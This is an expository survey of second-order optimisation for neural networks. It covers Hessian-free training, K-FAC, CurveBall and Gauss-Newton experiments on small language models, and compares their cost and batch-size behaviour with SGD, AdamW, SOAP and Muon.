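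Sequence training for speech favoured HF. In *Accelerating Hessian-Free Optimization for Deep Neural Networks by Implicit Preconditioning and Sampling*, Sainath, Horesh and colleagues (2013) explain that SGD works better on speech when each mini-batch mixes slices from many recordings. Sequence training has to process whole utterances, so small mini-batches contain many similar slices. HF avoids this problem by averaging its gradient over a very large batch, which also lets many machines share the work. The speed-up therefore came from the structure of the data and parallel hardware as well as the use of curvature.

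Even so, HF was slow on larger tasks. Training on 300 hours of telephone speech took about three weeks on 64 machines. Sainath and colleagues sped up HF by improving the preconditioner and starting with small samples that grew during training. On broadcast news, this cut training from 68.7 to 44.5 hours with the same word error rate of 17.8%. In their tests of the preconditioner, ordinary HF needed only 39 updates to reach the target loss. The network had probably already learned most of its task, since sequence training usually follows ordinary training with cross-entropy.

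It was less clear that HF suited the first stage, cross-entropy training, which can mix slices from different recordings freely, so SGD does not have the same handicap. Wiesler, Li and Xue took up the question in *Investigations on Hessian-Free Optimization for Cross-Entropy Training of Deep Neural Networks* because SGD slows down late in training and is hard to spread over machines. Wiesler followed this work with a new stochastic second-order method in *Optimization of Discriminative Models for Speech and Handwriting Recognition* (2017) and did not develop HF further there.

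By 2014, HF was no longer the only method used for sequence training. In *Sequence discriminative distributed training of long short-term memory recurrent neural networks*, Sak, Vinyals and colleagues (2014) used a form of SGD in which many machines update the weights without waiting for each other. In *Parallel deep neural network training for LVCSR tasks using blue gene/Q*, Sainath, Chung and colleagues (2014) noted that second-order training on CPU clusters was not always faster than SGD on a single GPU. Interest in HF lasted longer in speech recognition than elsewhere, however. In *A Distributed Optimisation Framework Combining Natural Gradient with Hessian-Free*, Haider, Zhang and colleagues (2021) again reported lower word error rates than with SGD or Adam, using orders of magnitude fewer updates.

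### Errors on new data

Sutskever and colleagues reported only training errors for the autoencoders, and a lower training error does not guarantee a lower error on new data. Other experiments gave mixed results. Krylov subspace descent had a lower held-out error than HF on five of the six tasks, but a higher one on CURVES. On CIFAR-10, Gauss-Newton's final test accuracy was ten percentage points higher than SGD's. SGD's accuracy had fallen from 63.1% to 60.9% as training continued, so stopping it earlier would have reduced the gap to about eight points.

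Kiros compared stochastic HF with SGD when both used dropout, which switches off random units during training to reduce overfitting. Networks trained with HF made 107 errors on the 10,000 MNIST test digits after 500 passes through the training data. In earlier work, networks trained with SGD made 100 to 115 errors after a few thousand passes. Without dropout, networks trained with HF made 159 errors, so dropout mattered more here than the choice of optimiser.

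Theory explains why no general rule has emerged. A model with more weights than training cases can usually fit its data in many ways, and the optimiser affects which fit training reaches. For example, if a linear model has two weights and a single training case, with both inputs equal to 1 and a target of 2, any weights that add up to 2 fit perfectly. Gradient descent from zero changes both weights equally and ends at (1, 1).

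Now suppose that, across all possible data, the second input is typically ten times as large as the first. The average curvatures are then 1 and 100. A method that corrects for curvature by dividing each slope by its average curvature moves 100 times as far along the first weight as along the second, and ends near (1.98, 0.02). If the true weights are (1, 1), gradient descent has found them and the corrected method will make large errors on new data, but the corrected method is almost right and gradient descent far off if they are (2, 0). Noise in the target also harms the corrected method less, because the noise barely affects the weight with the larger input.

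Amari, Ba, Grosse and colleagues (2020) analysed this trade-off in *When Does Preconditioning Help or Hurt Generalization?* for natural gradient descent, which corrects each update with a curvature matrix averaged over the whole data distribution. It generalised better than gradient descent when the labels were noisy, when the model could not represent the true relationship, or when the true weights were large where the inputs were small. Gradient descent did better with clean labels and a well-matched model. Their experiments with neural networks showed the same pattern.

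These results do not directly apply to HF, which estimates curvature from training data. With the one training case above and no preconditioner, CG would move along the gradient and reach (1, 1), as gradient descent does. The two methods can end at different weights when the curvature comes from a larger sample than the gradient, when a preconditioner rescales the weights, or when training stops early.

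In *Whitening and Second Order Optimization Both Make Information in the Dataset Unusable During Training*, Wadia, Duckworth and colleagues (2021) proved that a network with a fully connected first layer can generalise only from the pattern of similarities between examples. Whitening, which rescales the inputs so that they are uncorrelated and vary equally in every direction, can erase that pattern when there are at least as many input dimensions as examples. Some undamped second-order methods have a similar effect. In the paper's experiments, regularised second-order methods lost less of this information while still training faster than gradient descent, and they sometimes generalised better. HF's damping term is a regulariser of this kind, because it limits how far the method amplifies steps in the shallowest directions.

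## What does one update cost, and when is it worth paying?

Grosse estimates how much computation an update takes by counting forward and backward passes through the network, which is usually accurate to within about a factor of two.

An SGD update takes two passes, one forward and one backward. HF needs the same two for its gradient, and each CG step adds a product with G, which takes another two. An update with K CG steps therefore takes 2K + 2 passes. The 250 CG steps that Martens allowed bring the total to 502 passes, enough for 251 SGD updates, each on a different batch of the same size. Grosse concludes that HF is worth using only when CG reduces the number of updates by orders of magnitude.

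### The CURVES autoencoder

The settings that Martens published allow an estimate for a whole training run. On CURVES, each curvature-vector product covered 5,000 images and each gradient covered all 20,000. If training took 200 updates and every CG run reached its limit, the totals would be:

- **Products:** 200 × 250 × 5,000 = 250 million images, counting repeats
- **Gradients:** 200 × 20,000 = 4 million images

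A matrix-vector product takes about as much computation as a gradient on the same images, so the run would use the computation of about 254 million single-image gradients. That is equivalent to 12,700 passes through the training set, or about 2.5 million SGD updates on batches of 100.

This figure is an upper bound, because early CG runs stop well before the limit. Martens and Sutskever reported that, for this kind of autoencoder, CG reached the limit after the first 100 or so updates. If the same happened in the 2010 runs, the last 100 updates used 125 million image-products, so the total was at least half the upper bound. The estimate leaves out the forward passes that HF uses to compare saved solutions, but these would add only a few per cent.

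### Updates, computation, data and time

The table compares this ceiling with the SGD runs of Sutskever and colleagues on the same network. The comparison is rough because Martens gave 200 as a general figure, not a count for CURVES, and because SGD ended with a lower training error.

| Measure | HF, at most | SGD with momentum |
|---|---|---|
| Updates | 200 | 750,000 |
| Gradients and products computed one after another | 50,200 | 750,000 |
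| Images processed, counting repeats | 254 million | 150 million |

HF makes far fewer updates than SGD, but each update contains 250 CG steps that must run in sequence, because each step uses the result of the previous one. A computer can only divide the images within each step among its processors. If we count sequential steps instead of updates, HF's advantage shrinks from a factor of 3,750 to about 15. Its total computation is probably no smaller than SGD's, and may be larger.

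How long a run takes depends on the hardware. *Measuring the Effects of Data Parallelism on Neural Network Training* (Shallue, Lee and colleagues, 2018) notes that some large parallel systems take almost the same time per update over a range of batch sizes. If a machine could process 5,000 images as quickly as 200, the HF run would take about a fifteenth as long as the SGD run. If its processing time grew in proportion to the number of images, the HF run could take up to 1.7 times as long as the SGD run.

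HF also processes new data slowly, because CG uses the same 5,000 images up to 250 times before the weights change. This hardly matters on a training set of 20,000 images, which both methods use many times. Martens and Sutskever acknowledge that SGD has a distinct advantage on very large datasets, where it can make good progress with gradients from a small fraction of the examples.

### Gradient noise and the critical batch size

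McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, worked out how much a larger batch helps by reducing the noise in the gradient. Let g be the true gradient, and let Σ be the covariance matrix of the gradients of single examples, which measures how widely they scatter around g. Averaging over B examples divides this covariance by B. If an update moves the weights by −α times the estimated gradient, the quadratic model predicts an average loss of

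L(w) − α|g|² + ½α²[gᵀHg + tr(HΣ)/B],

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The term with B is the harm that noise does, and it is greatest where noise falls along directions of high curvature. With the best step size, the expected fall in the loss is

ΔL_max / (1 + B_noise/B), with B_noise = tr(HΣ) / gᵀHg.

Here ΔL_max is the decrease in loss that a noiseless gradient would give, and B_noise is the gradient noise scale. Doubling the batch size nearly doubles the progress per update when the batch is much smaller than B_noise, but adds almost nothing when it is much larger.

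A similar rule describes whole training runs. Let S be the number of updates needed to reach a given loss and E the number of examples processed, with S_min and E_min as their lowest possible values. Then

S = S_min(1 + B_crit/B) and E = E_min(1 + B/B_crit),

where B_crit = E_min/S_min is the critical batch size. Suppose S_min is 1,000 updates and E_min is 1 million examples, so B_crit is 1,000. The cost then varies with batch size as follows:

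| Batch size | Updates | Examples processed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 11,000 | 1.1 million |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 2 million |
| 10,000 | 1,100 | 11 million |

Increasing the batch size from 100 to 1,000 examples saves 9,000 updates and less than doubles the computation. Increasing it again to 10,000 saves only 900 more updates and multiplies the computation by more than five.

McCandlish and colleagues trained networks at many batch sizes, tuning the learning rate for each, and most runs fitted this rule well. The critical batch size ranged from about 20 for an autoencoder on photographs of house numbers to thousands for image classifiers on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs. They estimated it at over 10 million for agents playing the full version of the video game Dota 2. The critical batch size typically rose tenfold or more during a training run. The noise scale predicted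 it only to within an order of magnitude, partly because they mostly used a simpler version, tr(Σ)/|g|², which ignores differences in curvature.

Shallue and colleagues found the same pattern in 35 combinations of network, dataset and training algorithm. At first, doubling the batch size halved the number of updates needed. Further increases then helped less, and eventually made no difference. The team tuned the learning rate and other settings separately at each batch size, so poor tuning is unlikely to explain the plateau.

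These results help separate the effects of batch size and curvature in the early HF experiments. On MNIST, HF's gradient batches were 600 times as large as SGD batches of 100. This difference could account for a 600-fold drop in updates only if returns did not diminish up to that size. The house-number autoencoder had a critical batch size of about 20, which suggests that returns would have diminished much earlier. The MNIST autoencoder may have had a much larger critical batch size, especially late in training, but batch size alone probably doesn't explain why HF needed so few updates.

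### Why accurate curvature needs large batches

Correcting for curvature also amplifies noise, as the two-variable valley q shows. Suppose the slopes from single examples scatter around the true slope with a standard deviation of 100 in each direction. The next table gives the average height above the minimum after one step from the origin, where the height is 50.5. Gradient descent uses a step size of 0.01, and Newton's method uses the exact curvature.

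| Batch size | Gradient descent | Newton's method |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.995 | 50.5 |
| 10,000 | 0.495 | 0.505 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.490 | 0.005 |

With a batch of 100, Newton's method makes no progress on average, even though its curvature is exact. The true slope along the valley is 1, but the noise in its estimate has a standard deviation of 10. Newton's method takes the full step calculated from this estimate, while gradient descent moves only a hundredth as far. With a million examples, the noise is small and the Newton step lands very close to the minimum. Gradient descent still moves slowly along the valley, however accurate its gradient is. This is a simple case of the noisy quadratic model, which researchers use to study how noise and curvature interact.

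Damping would reduce the effect of the noise on the Newton step, but only by shortening the move along the valley. A second-order method therefore has to behave more like gradient descent when the batch is small.

The valley also suggests why larger batches become more useful as training goes on. The noise scale is about 1 at the origin and about 1 million at (0, 1), where only the error along the valley remains. It rises because the slope in the shallow direction is much harder to distinguish from the noise than the slope in the steep direction was.

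Momentum, which also speeds up progress along shallow directions, behaves as this account predicts. Shallue and colleagues found that SGD needed the same number of updates with and without momentum at small batch sizes. At larger batch sizes, SGD with momentum needed significantly fewer, because its returns from increasing the batch size started to diminish at a larger size. They did not test second-order methods, but the same reasoning applies to them.

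### K-FAC

HF has to gather information about the curvature again at every update, apart from what it carries over in CG's starting point. *Optimizing Neural Networks with Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature* (Martens and Grosse, 2015) proposed K-FAC, which stores this information in an approximate curvature matrix and reuses it across updates. K-FAC can invert this matrix directly, so it doesn't need a long CG run.

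The approximation exploits the structure of a layer. For one training case, the gradient for a layer's weights is D_s·aᵀ, where a holds the layer's inputs and D_s holds the slopes for its sums. The layer's part of the curvature matrix is then the average of

aaᵀ ⊗ D_s D_sᵀ.

The symbol ⊗ stands for the Kronecker product, which multiplies each entry of the first matrix by the entire second matrix. K-FAC replaces the average of this product with the product of two averages, A ⊗ S, where A is the average of aaᵀ and S is the average of D_s D_sᵀ. To compute S, it samples targets from the network's predictions instead of using the true targets. A ⊗ S therefore approximates the Fisher information matrix, which equals G for the standard loss functions.

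The replacement is exact if the inputs and slopes are independent, but they usually aren't. For example, suppose a weight has inputs of 1 and 3 in two training cases, with slopes of 3 and 1. The average squared product is 9. The average squared input and the average squared slope are both 5, so K-FAC would multiply them and estimate 25. Martens and Grosse call this a major approximation, but they found that it captured the coarse structure of the matrix in a small network.

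In return, the matrix becomes easy to store and invert. The MNIST autoencoder has a layer with 1,000 inputs and 500 outputs. Leaving out the biases, its part of the curvature matrix has 250 billion entries, while A and S together have 1.25 million. The inverse of A ⊗ S is A⁻¹ ⊗ S⁻¹, so the corrected gradient is

S⁻¹ V A⁻¹,

where V is the layer's ordinary gradient, arranged as a matrix. The simplest version of K-FAC ignores the curvature that links weights in different layers and applies this formula to each layer separately.

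K-FAC spreads the remaining computation over many updates. It keeps running averages of A and S, so its curvature estimate draws on many mini-batches, whereas HF uses only one. Martens and Grosse recomputed the inverses every 20 updates and found that this made the updates only modestly worse, since the curvature changes slowly. They also used only a fraction of each mini-batch for the curvature calculations. Grosse estimates that an update can take as little as 1.5 times the computation of an SGD update, although very wide layers need further approximations.

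Martens and Grosse compared K-FAC with SGD on the CURVES, MNIST and FACES autoencoders. Both methods started from the same weights and ran on the same graphics processor. SGD used Nesterov momentum with the schedule that Sutskever and colleagues had developed for these tasks. Its batches contained 250 or 500 images, while K-FAC's grew from 1,000 images to the whole training set over the first 500 updates.

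K-FAC made orders of magnitude more progress per update than the baseline, partly because it used much larger batches. It also reduced the training error much faster in elapsed time, which includes the time spent processing the larger batches. This is better evidence for second-order methods than most of the earlier comparisons, because the baseline was strong and the comparison measured elapsed time. However, it covers only the training error of three autoencoders.

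The gain depended on momentum as well as the approximate matrix. Without momentum, K-FAC was not significantly faster than SGD. K-FAC sets the size of its new step and the fraction of the previous update to keep by minimising the quadratic model over both, which takes only a couple of exact curvature-vector products per update. On a fixed quadratic without noise, this is equivalent to CG with K-FAC's matrix as the preconditioner, except that the weights move after every CG step.

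Martens and Grosse varied the batch size in a separate test on MNIST. Doubling K-FAC's batch size tended to more than double its progress per update, while SGD gained much less. They concluded that gradient noise was K-FAC's main limitation later in training, as one would expect of a method that already corrects for much of the curvature. K-FAC's gains from larger batches also make it well suited to training across many machines, which can compute large batches in parallel and need to exchange results less often when there are fewer updates.

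K-FAC also saved time on image classification. *Three Mechanisms of Weight Decay Regularization* (2018) compared it with SGD and Adam on two convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10. K-FAC used batches of 640 images and the other methods used 128, so it made a fifth as many updates per pass through the data. Each pass took longer with K-FAC, but the training loss still fell faster in elapsed time. More recent optimisers, such as SOAP and Muon, also treat each layer's weights as a matrix instead of rescaling every weight separately.

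### CurveBall

A second way to spread the cost is to leave the quadratic unfinished and keep working on it as the weights move. Henriques, Ehrhardt and colleagues (2018), in *Small steps and giant leaps*, did this with a method called CurveBall. It keeps one running solution, z, and improves it once per update:

z ← ρz − β(Gz + g), then w ← w + z.

The expression in brackets is the gradient of the quadratic model at z. If the weights stayed fixed and ρ were 1, repeating the first line with a small enough β would bring z to the model's minimum, −G⁻¹g. In practice the weights change each time, so the minimum keeps moving as z is updated. The factor ρ, slightly below 1, gradually reduces the influence of old information on z.

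Without the term Gz, this is ordinary SGD with momentum. Gz shrinks z quickly in steep directions and slowly in shallow ones, so old movement persists where it is most useful. HF also starts each CG run from an old solution, but then takes many steps to improve it. Henriques and colleagues tried cutting CG to one step per update and found the result extremely unstable, so they replaced the CG step with the gradient step above.

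CurveBall adds two forward-mode passes to the two passes of an SGD update. The first multiplies z by J, and the existing backward pass also computes the rest of the product. The second lets CurveBall calculate ρ and β from the quadratic model, so the experimenter does not have to tune them. Each update therefore takes four passes, about twice the computation of an SGD update, while an HF update with 250 CG steps takes 502 passes.

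On the Rosenbrock function, CurveBall reached the minimum in 13 steps on average, against 370 for SGD with momentum. The differences were much smaller on neural networks. The table lists the best training error, then the best validation error (measured on images outside the training set), both as percentages. The CurveBall results come from the version that adjusts its damping.

| Network and data | CurveBall | SGD with momentum | Adam |
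|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | 14.1 / 19.9 | 18.9 / 21.1 | 15.7 / 19.7 |
| Same network with batch normalisation | 7.6 / 16.3 | 10.0 / 16.1 | 9.6 / 16.1 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.7 / 15.3 | 2.1 / 12.8 | 1.4 / 14.0 |
| VGG-f, 100 classes of ImageNet | 10.3 / 33.5 | 32.9 / 41.7 | 13.2 / 35.9 |

CurveBall had the lowest training error every time, but its validation error was clearly the best only on ImageNet. On ResNet-18 it overfitted, and dropout reduced its validation error to 13.5%, still above SGD's 12.8%. For the small network, Henriques and colleagues say only that CurveBall was competitive with SGD and Adam in elapsed time. They tried learning rates a factor of ten apart for the first-order methods there, so finer tuning might have narrowed the gap.

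Their results for K-FAC were less favourable than those of Martens and Grosse. On a small MNIST classifier, K-FAC progressed more slowly than the other methods until its curvature estimates had settled. Keeping old curvature information saves work later, but a short training run may end before that saving makes up for the slow start.

### Where costly updates still pay

According to Grosse, HF helps more when the loss is ill-conditioned, while SGD helps more when the gradients are noisy, because it can process many more batches in the same time. Since 2010, better initialisation and network designs have improved the conditioning of commonly used networks, which has reduced HF's advantage.

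Extra computation per update can be worthwhile when data is harder to get than computation. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by acting and observing the results, and each action may involve a physical robot, so it helps to compute more on one batch of experience if that reduces the number of actions. Grosse's examples of second-order methods in this field are TRPO, which uses conjugate gradient, and ACKTR, which uses Kronecker factors. But PPO, one of the most successful alternatives, takes several ordinary gradient steps on each batch, so reusing data doesn't necessarily require curvature information.

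Second-order updates may also be useful in scientific computing. Grosse singles out quantum simulations by Pfau and colleagues, where a neural network represents the wavefunction of a system of electrons and its unusual design may leave ill-conditioning a serious problem. These simulations can also generate as many sample positions as computing time allows, so a large batch can reduce the noise that would otherwise spoil a second-order update. Physics-informed networks, which learn to satisfy a differential equation at chosen points, share this advantage when points can be generated at will. In both cases, an accurate solution may depend on progress along shallow directions, where a first-order method would be very slow.

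## How many updates do language models need with full Gauss-Newton steps?

In *The Potential of Second-Order Optimization for LLMs*, Abreu, Kakade and colleagues (2025) trained small language models with updates close to full Gauss-Newton steps. They wanted to know how much performance today's optimisers lose by approximating the curvature matrix, so they counted updates and gave little weight to the computation each one required. Their larger model reached the target loss in 54 updates, compared with 292 for SOAP, the best practical optimiser they tested.

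A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts each token from the ones before it. Its loss is the average cross-entropy of these predictions. At the target loss of 3.25, the model typically gives the correct token a probability of about 4%.

### Curvature information in AdamW, SOAP and Muon

AdamW is Adam with a separate step that shrinks the weights slightly at every update. For each weight, it divides a running average of the gradient by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient. The squared gradients act as a crude diagonal estimate of curvature, so AdamW can't correct for curvature along directions that combine many weights.

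SOAP builds on a method called Shampoo. Let D be the gradient for one layer, arranged as a matrix. Shampoo keeps running averages of DDᵀ and DᵀD, which record how the gradient's rows vary together and how its columns do, and multiplies the gradient on each side by the inverse fourth root of the matching average. Like K-FAC, Shampoo approximates the layer's part of the Gauss-Newton matrix by a Kronecker product. SOAP uses the eigenvectors of the two averages as new axes, runs Adam along those axes and converts the result back. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (Khona, Vavre and colleagues, 2026) points out that SOAP would be the same as AdamW if the eigenvectors lined up with single weights.

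Muon stores only a momentum matrix, M, with no curvature estimate. M can be written as UΣVᵀ, where the diagonal matrix Σ holds the strengths of M along different directions. Muon updates the weights with UVᵀ, which sets all the strengths to 1, so it moves equally far in two directions even if the momentum is 100 times stronger in one of them. In practice it approximates UVᵀ with a few matrix multiplications, known as Newton-Schulz iterations. Khona and colleagues note that Shampoo without its running averages gives the same update, so Muon can be seen as Shampoo using only the current gradient. Muon applies only to weight matrices. In the version that *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) describes, AdamW trains the embeddings, the output layer and the one-dimensional parameters.

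All three methods treat layers separately, and AdamW treats every weight separately. None of them uses the curvature that links weights in different layers.

### A Gauss-Newton update with Muon inside

Abreu and colleagues trained LLaMA-style transformers with 45 million and 150 million weights on C4, a large collection of web text. They started every run from a checkpoint trained with AdamW on 5% of the "Chinchilla-optimal" amount of data. The full amount is about 20 tokens per weight, or 3 billion tokens for the 150M model, so that model's AdamW training used about 150 million tokens.

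Each Gauss-Newton update then had four stages:

1. Replace the network with its linear approximation at the current weights, and the cross-entropy with its quadratic approximation at the current outputs. The result is the quadratic model with curvature matrix G.
2. Start from the solution of the previous update, as HF does.
3. Minimise the quadratic with N steps of Muon. Each inner step uses a new batch of 128 sequences of 1,024 tokens, or about 131,000 tokens.
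4. Compute the true loss at 1, 0.71, 0.5, 0.35 and 0.25 times the proposed move, and change the weights by the best of these.

The batch size of an update is the total number of tokens in its N inner batches. HF had to reuse one mini-batch for a whole CG run, but Muon works with a new sample at every inner step, so the inner loop uses each of the update's sequences only once.

An inner step needs the gradient of the quadratic at the proposed move p, which is g + Gp. As in CurveBall, the product with G adds one forward pass to the usual two passes. This is consistent with Abreu and colleagues' statement that their implementation is about 1.5 times slower than standard training. The running times they list differ by more than that. On one GPU, the 45M model took two to three hours with the practical optimisers and one to two days with Gauss-Newton. They may not have used the faster implementation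 for all of these runs.

The line search was essential for stable training. Starting each inner run from the previous solution also helped, provided it was the solution from before the line search shortened it. Martens had found the same in 2010. Abreu and colleagues infer from the benefit of reusing solutions that their inner runs did not reach the exact minimum, so more work in the inner runs might have reduced the number of updates further.

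### Fifty-four updates

Abreu and colleagues counted each method's updates using a batch well beyond that method's critical batch size, so large that more data per update would hardly reduce the count. The table gives the results for the 150M model. Muon's figure is approximate because it comes from their statement that Gauss-Newton needed 16 times fewer updates. The last column is the number of updates times the batch size.

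| Method | Tokens per update | Updates to reach 3.25 | Total tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Gauss-Newton | 240 million | 54 | 13 billion |
| Layer-by-layer Gauss-Newton | 120 million | 78 | 9 billion |
| SOAP | 240 million | 292 | 70 billion |
| Muon | 40 million | about 860 | about 35 billion |

SOAP took 5.4 times as many updates as full Gauss-Newton with the same batch size. The amount of data per update cannot explain this difference, which makes the comparison cleaner than any of the early ones between HF and SGD. Much of the advantage came at the start. After ten updates, the Gauss-Newton loss was below 3.75, while the other methods had barely improved on the warm-up. The learning rates that worked best for those methods over a whole run made their first updates unstable.

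The counts exclude the warm-up, which took about 125 updates if AdamW used batches of 1.2 million tokens, the smallest size in the later comparison. The comparison is still fair because all the methods shared this warm-up, but 54 updates would not train this model from random weights.

In a second experiment, each method trained the 150M model on the same 3 billion tokens, divided into batches of different sizes. Gauss-Newton and SOAP reached similar losses with batches of up to 4 million tokens, but Gauss-Newton reached lower losses with larger batches. With batches of 120 million tokens, it made only 20 updates and reached a loss of 3.45. AdamW ended above 4.4 at that batch size, although it reached 3.4 with batches of 1.2 million.

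As batch size increased, the number of updates needed to reach a loss of 3.4 followed the same pattern. It stopped falling at about 4 million tokens for AdamW. For SOAP and Muon, it fell more slowly up to 12 million and had almost stopped falling by 40 million, while for Gauss-Newton it was still falling at 40 million. K-FAC had also gained more from larger batches than SGD in earlier work.

### The work inside an update

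Each of the 54 updates uses a batch of 240 million tokens, split into inner batches of 131,000 tokens. An update therefore takes about 1,830 inner steps of Muon, and the whole run takes about 99,000. These steps have to be done one after another.

SOAP took 292 sequential steps. Its batches were just as large, but many machines can compute the gradient for different parts of a batch at the same time. With enough hardware, SOAP would finish long before this version of Gauss-Newton, despite processing five times as much data. HF had the same weakness. Abreu and colleagues say they were studying the limits of second-order information and were not proposing an optimiser that needs less computation.

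Their choice of inner solver also suggests an upper limit on the results. If the quadratic model matched the true loss perfectly, each inner step would be an ordinary Muon update with a batch of 131,000 tokens, and 1,830 of them would reach the same weights as 1,830 updates of normal training. Errors in the quadratic can presumably only make the result worse. Abreu and colleagues therefore treat the result of training with Muon on the true loss, at the inner batch size, as the best their method could achieve. This benchmark is sensible, but the limit isn't proven, because a convex quadratic might occasionally be easier to minimise than the true loss.

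The method was therefore never likely to beat small-batch Muon on the same data. Muon could have made 99,000 real updates with the same 13 billion tokens, using less compute per step, and would probably have ended with a loss at least as low. The experiment measures how long training can continue on one quadratic before it needs a new one. For this model after its warm-up, about 1,830 inner steps on each of 54 quadratics were enough. SOAP's 292 updates show that the directions it gets from its approximate curvature move the weights much less far per update.

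### Keeping the exact loss

A Gauss-Newton step approximates the network as linear and the loss as quadratic. Abreu and colleagues separated the two approximations with a variant called GN-prox-linear, which keeps the linear approximation of the network but computes the exact cross-entropy of its outputs.

The exact loss and its quadratic approximation can differ a great deal on a single prediction. With two possible answers, the cross-entropy is log(1 + e^(−z)), where z is the network's score for the right answer minus its score for the wrong one. At z = 0, the slope is −0.5 and the curvature is 0.25, so the quadratic reaches its minimum at z = 2 and then rises, while the exact loss keeps falling as z grows. At z = −4, where the network is confidently wrong, the exact loss is nearly straight, with a curvature of only about 0.018. The quadratic fitted there has its minimum near z = 52, far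 beyond any useful correction.

Even so, the two methods reached almost the same loss on the 150M model, so the quadratic approximation of the cross-entropy seems to do very little harm when averaged over many predictions. The remaining shortfall at large batch sizes must come mainly from treating the network as linear, or from the inner solver. However, GN-prox-linear did not need a line search and worked best with a different learning-rate schedule, so the quadratic may produce steps that are too long, which the line search then shortens.

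Abreu and colleagues conclude that higher-order terms of the loss, taken as a function of the network's outputs, may not be critical for fast convergence. Neither version includes the curvature of the network itself, the part of the Hessian that G leaves out, so the comparison can't show whether that part would help. *Error whitening* (2026) argues that leaving it out is an advantage, and that Gauss-Newton should be treated as a method in its own right rather than a form of Newton's method that needs less computation.

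### One layer at a time

The layer-by-layer version tests how much the curvature between layers matters. It builds a separate quadratic for each layer while holding the other layers fixed, minimises each quadratic independently and then combines the updates. The combined update can overshoot because each layer's update may correct the whole error by itself.

In the two-weight network, whose target is 4, the full Gauss-Newton step raises both weights by 1.5. Without the off-diagonal entries of G, each weight moves by 3, because its quadratic treats the other weight as fixed, and the output jumps to 16. A line search can correct this by shortening the step. Multiplying it by 0.35 gives an output of about 4.2 and cuts the loss from 4.5 to 0.02. The missing curvature changes only the length of the step here because the two weights are symmetrical, but in a real network it would also change the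 direction.

Abreu and colleagues found that the layer-by-layer version needed smaller steps, so they extended the line search down to 0.04 times the proposed move. With this change, the layer-by-layer version nearly matched the full method on a fixed 3 billion tokens with batches of up to 40 million. It reached a loss of 3.25 in 78 updates, 1.4 times as many as the full method needed, while SOAP needed 3.7 times as many as the layer-by-layer version. Its batches were half the size of those used for the other two methods, so part of its gap to the full method may come from batch size rather than from ignoring curvature between layers.

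This result is useful for designing optimisers because SOAP and Muon also work one layer at a time. That restriction therefore cannot explain most of the gap between SOAP and full Gauss-Newton. Most of the gap must come from how SOAP approximates the curvature inside each layer, or from how it uses that approximation. SOAP summarises past gradients and takes one step per batch, while the layer-by-layer version of Gauss-Newton takes about 900 inner steps on an exact quadratic. It isn't clear from these experiments how much of the benefit comes from the exact matrix and how much from the extra steps.

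### Size and tuning

A model with 150 million weights is tiny by current standards, and the experiments used a single dataset and reported only the loss. Abreu and colleagues also acknowledge that there may be better ways to stabilise or apply Gauss-Newton steps. They tuned all the methods extensively on the model with 45 million weights, but had to tune Gauss-Newton by hand on the 150-million-weight model because of the compute required.

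The 5.4-fold gain over SOAP is more trustworthy than the 16-fold gain over Muon, because a further search over learning rates was run only for SOAP and Gauss-Newton. For the runs to a loss of 3.25, AdamW and Muon reused settings from the earlier runs with batches of 40 million tokens. Those earlier runs covered 3 billion tokens, or about 75 updates, while the Muon run to 3.25 took about 860. A learning rate that suits a very short run may be wrong for one more than ten times as long.

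### How much of the gap have practical optimisers closed?

Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment on a larger model. In the workshop talk *Adam, Gauss–Newton, and What's Left on the Table for Second-Order Preconditioning*, Kakade (2025) described full Gauss-Newton as an "oracle" for judging other methods. Most work since then has gone into methods that approximate curvature with a manageable amount of computation.

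At ordinary batch sizes, these methods are modestly faster than AdamW. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) compared 11 optimisers and found that SOAP was 1.2 to 1.3 times faster than AdamW on models with 300 million and 520 million weights. Several earlier papers had reported speed-ups of two or more, but some of them had given AdamW too low a learning rate, the same weakness as in early comparisons between second-order methods and SGD. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) found a speed-up of about 1.4 for Muon, SOAP and Shampoo on models with up to 1.4 billion weights, but only with careful rules for adjusting the settings as models grow. Its batches held just 120,000 tokens, so larger ones might have favoured these methods more.

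In one track of the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, entrants train a fixed 124M-parameter model to a target loss in as few updates as possible. They may change only the optimiser and related settings, such as the initialisation and learning rate. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes two weeks in which AI agents made about 10,000 training runs for this track. Their best entry took 2,930 updates and combined a variant of Muon with SOAP for some layers. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* later reported a best of 2,600 updates for humans and 2,726 for agents, down from a baseline of 3,290.

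That is a reduction of 21%, far short of a factor of five. But a run of this kind uses only about half a million tokens per update, and the Gauss-Newton results suggest there is little to gain over SOAP at that batch size. Adding more curvature information to Muon has also brought small gains here. *The Newton-Muon Optimizer* (2026) corrects Muon's update for the way each layer's inputs vary together, which is the information in K-FAC's matrix A. On an early version of the speedrun, it needed 6% fewer updates and about 4% less time than Muon.

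The gap is large only with very large batches, where the evidence is harder to compare. Khona and colleagues at NVIDIA trained much larger models with batches of 25 million to 100 million tokens. Muon and SOAP still trained well as the batch grew, while AdamW became unstable and gained less and less. A model with 72 billion weights trained on a trillion tokens reached a lower loss with Muon and batches of 50 million tokens than with AdamW and batches of 25 million. The Muon run used about half as many updates, although its average on mathematics tests was three points lower.

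These models are mixtures of experts, in which each token passes through only a few of many parallel sub-networks. In one of the 30-billion-weight models, a token uses 8 of 128 experts, so a batch of 100 million tokens gives each expert only about 6 million. Most of the weights are therefore never trained at the extreme batch sizes of the Gauss-Newton experiment. Larger models trained to lower losses can also make use of larger batches. So NVIDIA's results show that Muon and SOAP work at the batch sizes of large training runs, but not that either method has moved closer to full Gauss-Newton.

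Large batches also made SOAP harder to run. To save time, its standard version recomputes its eigenvectors only every ten updates or so, and it leaves the current gradient out of that calculation. In tests by Khona and colleagues, this caused loss spikes in a model with 621 million weights and made training diverge in one with 8 billion. Recomputing the eigenvectors at every update, with the current gradient included, removed the problem. When a run makes fewer and larger updates, curvature information goes out of date sooner, so methods such as K-FAC and SOAP save less by reusing it.

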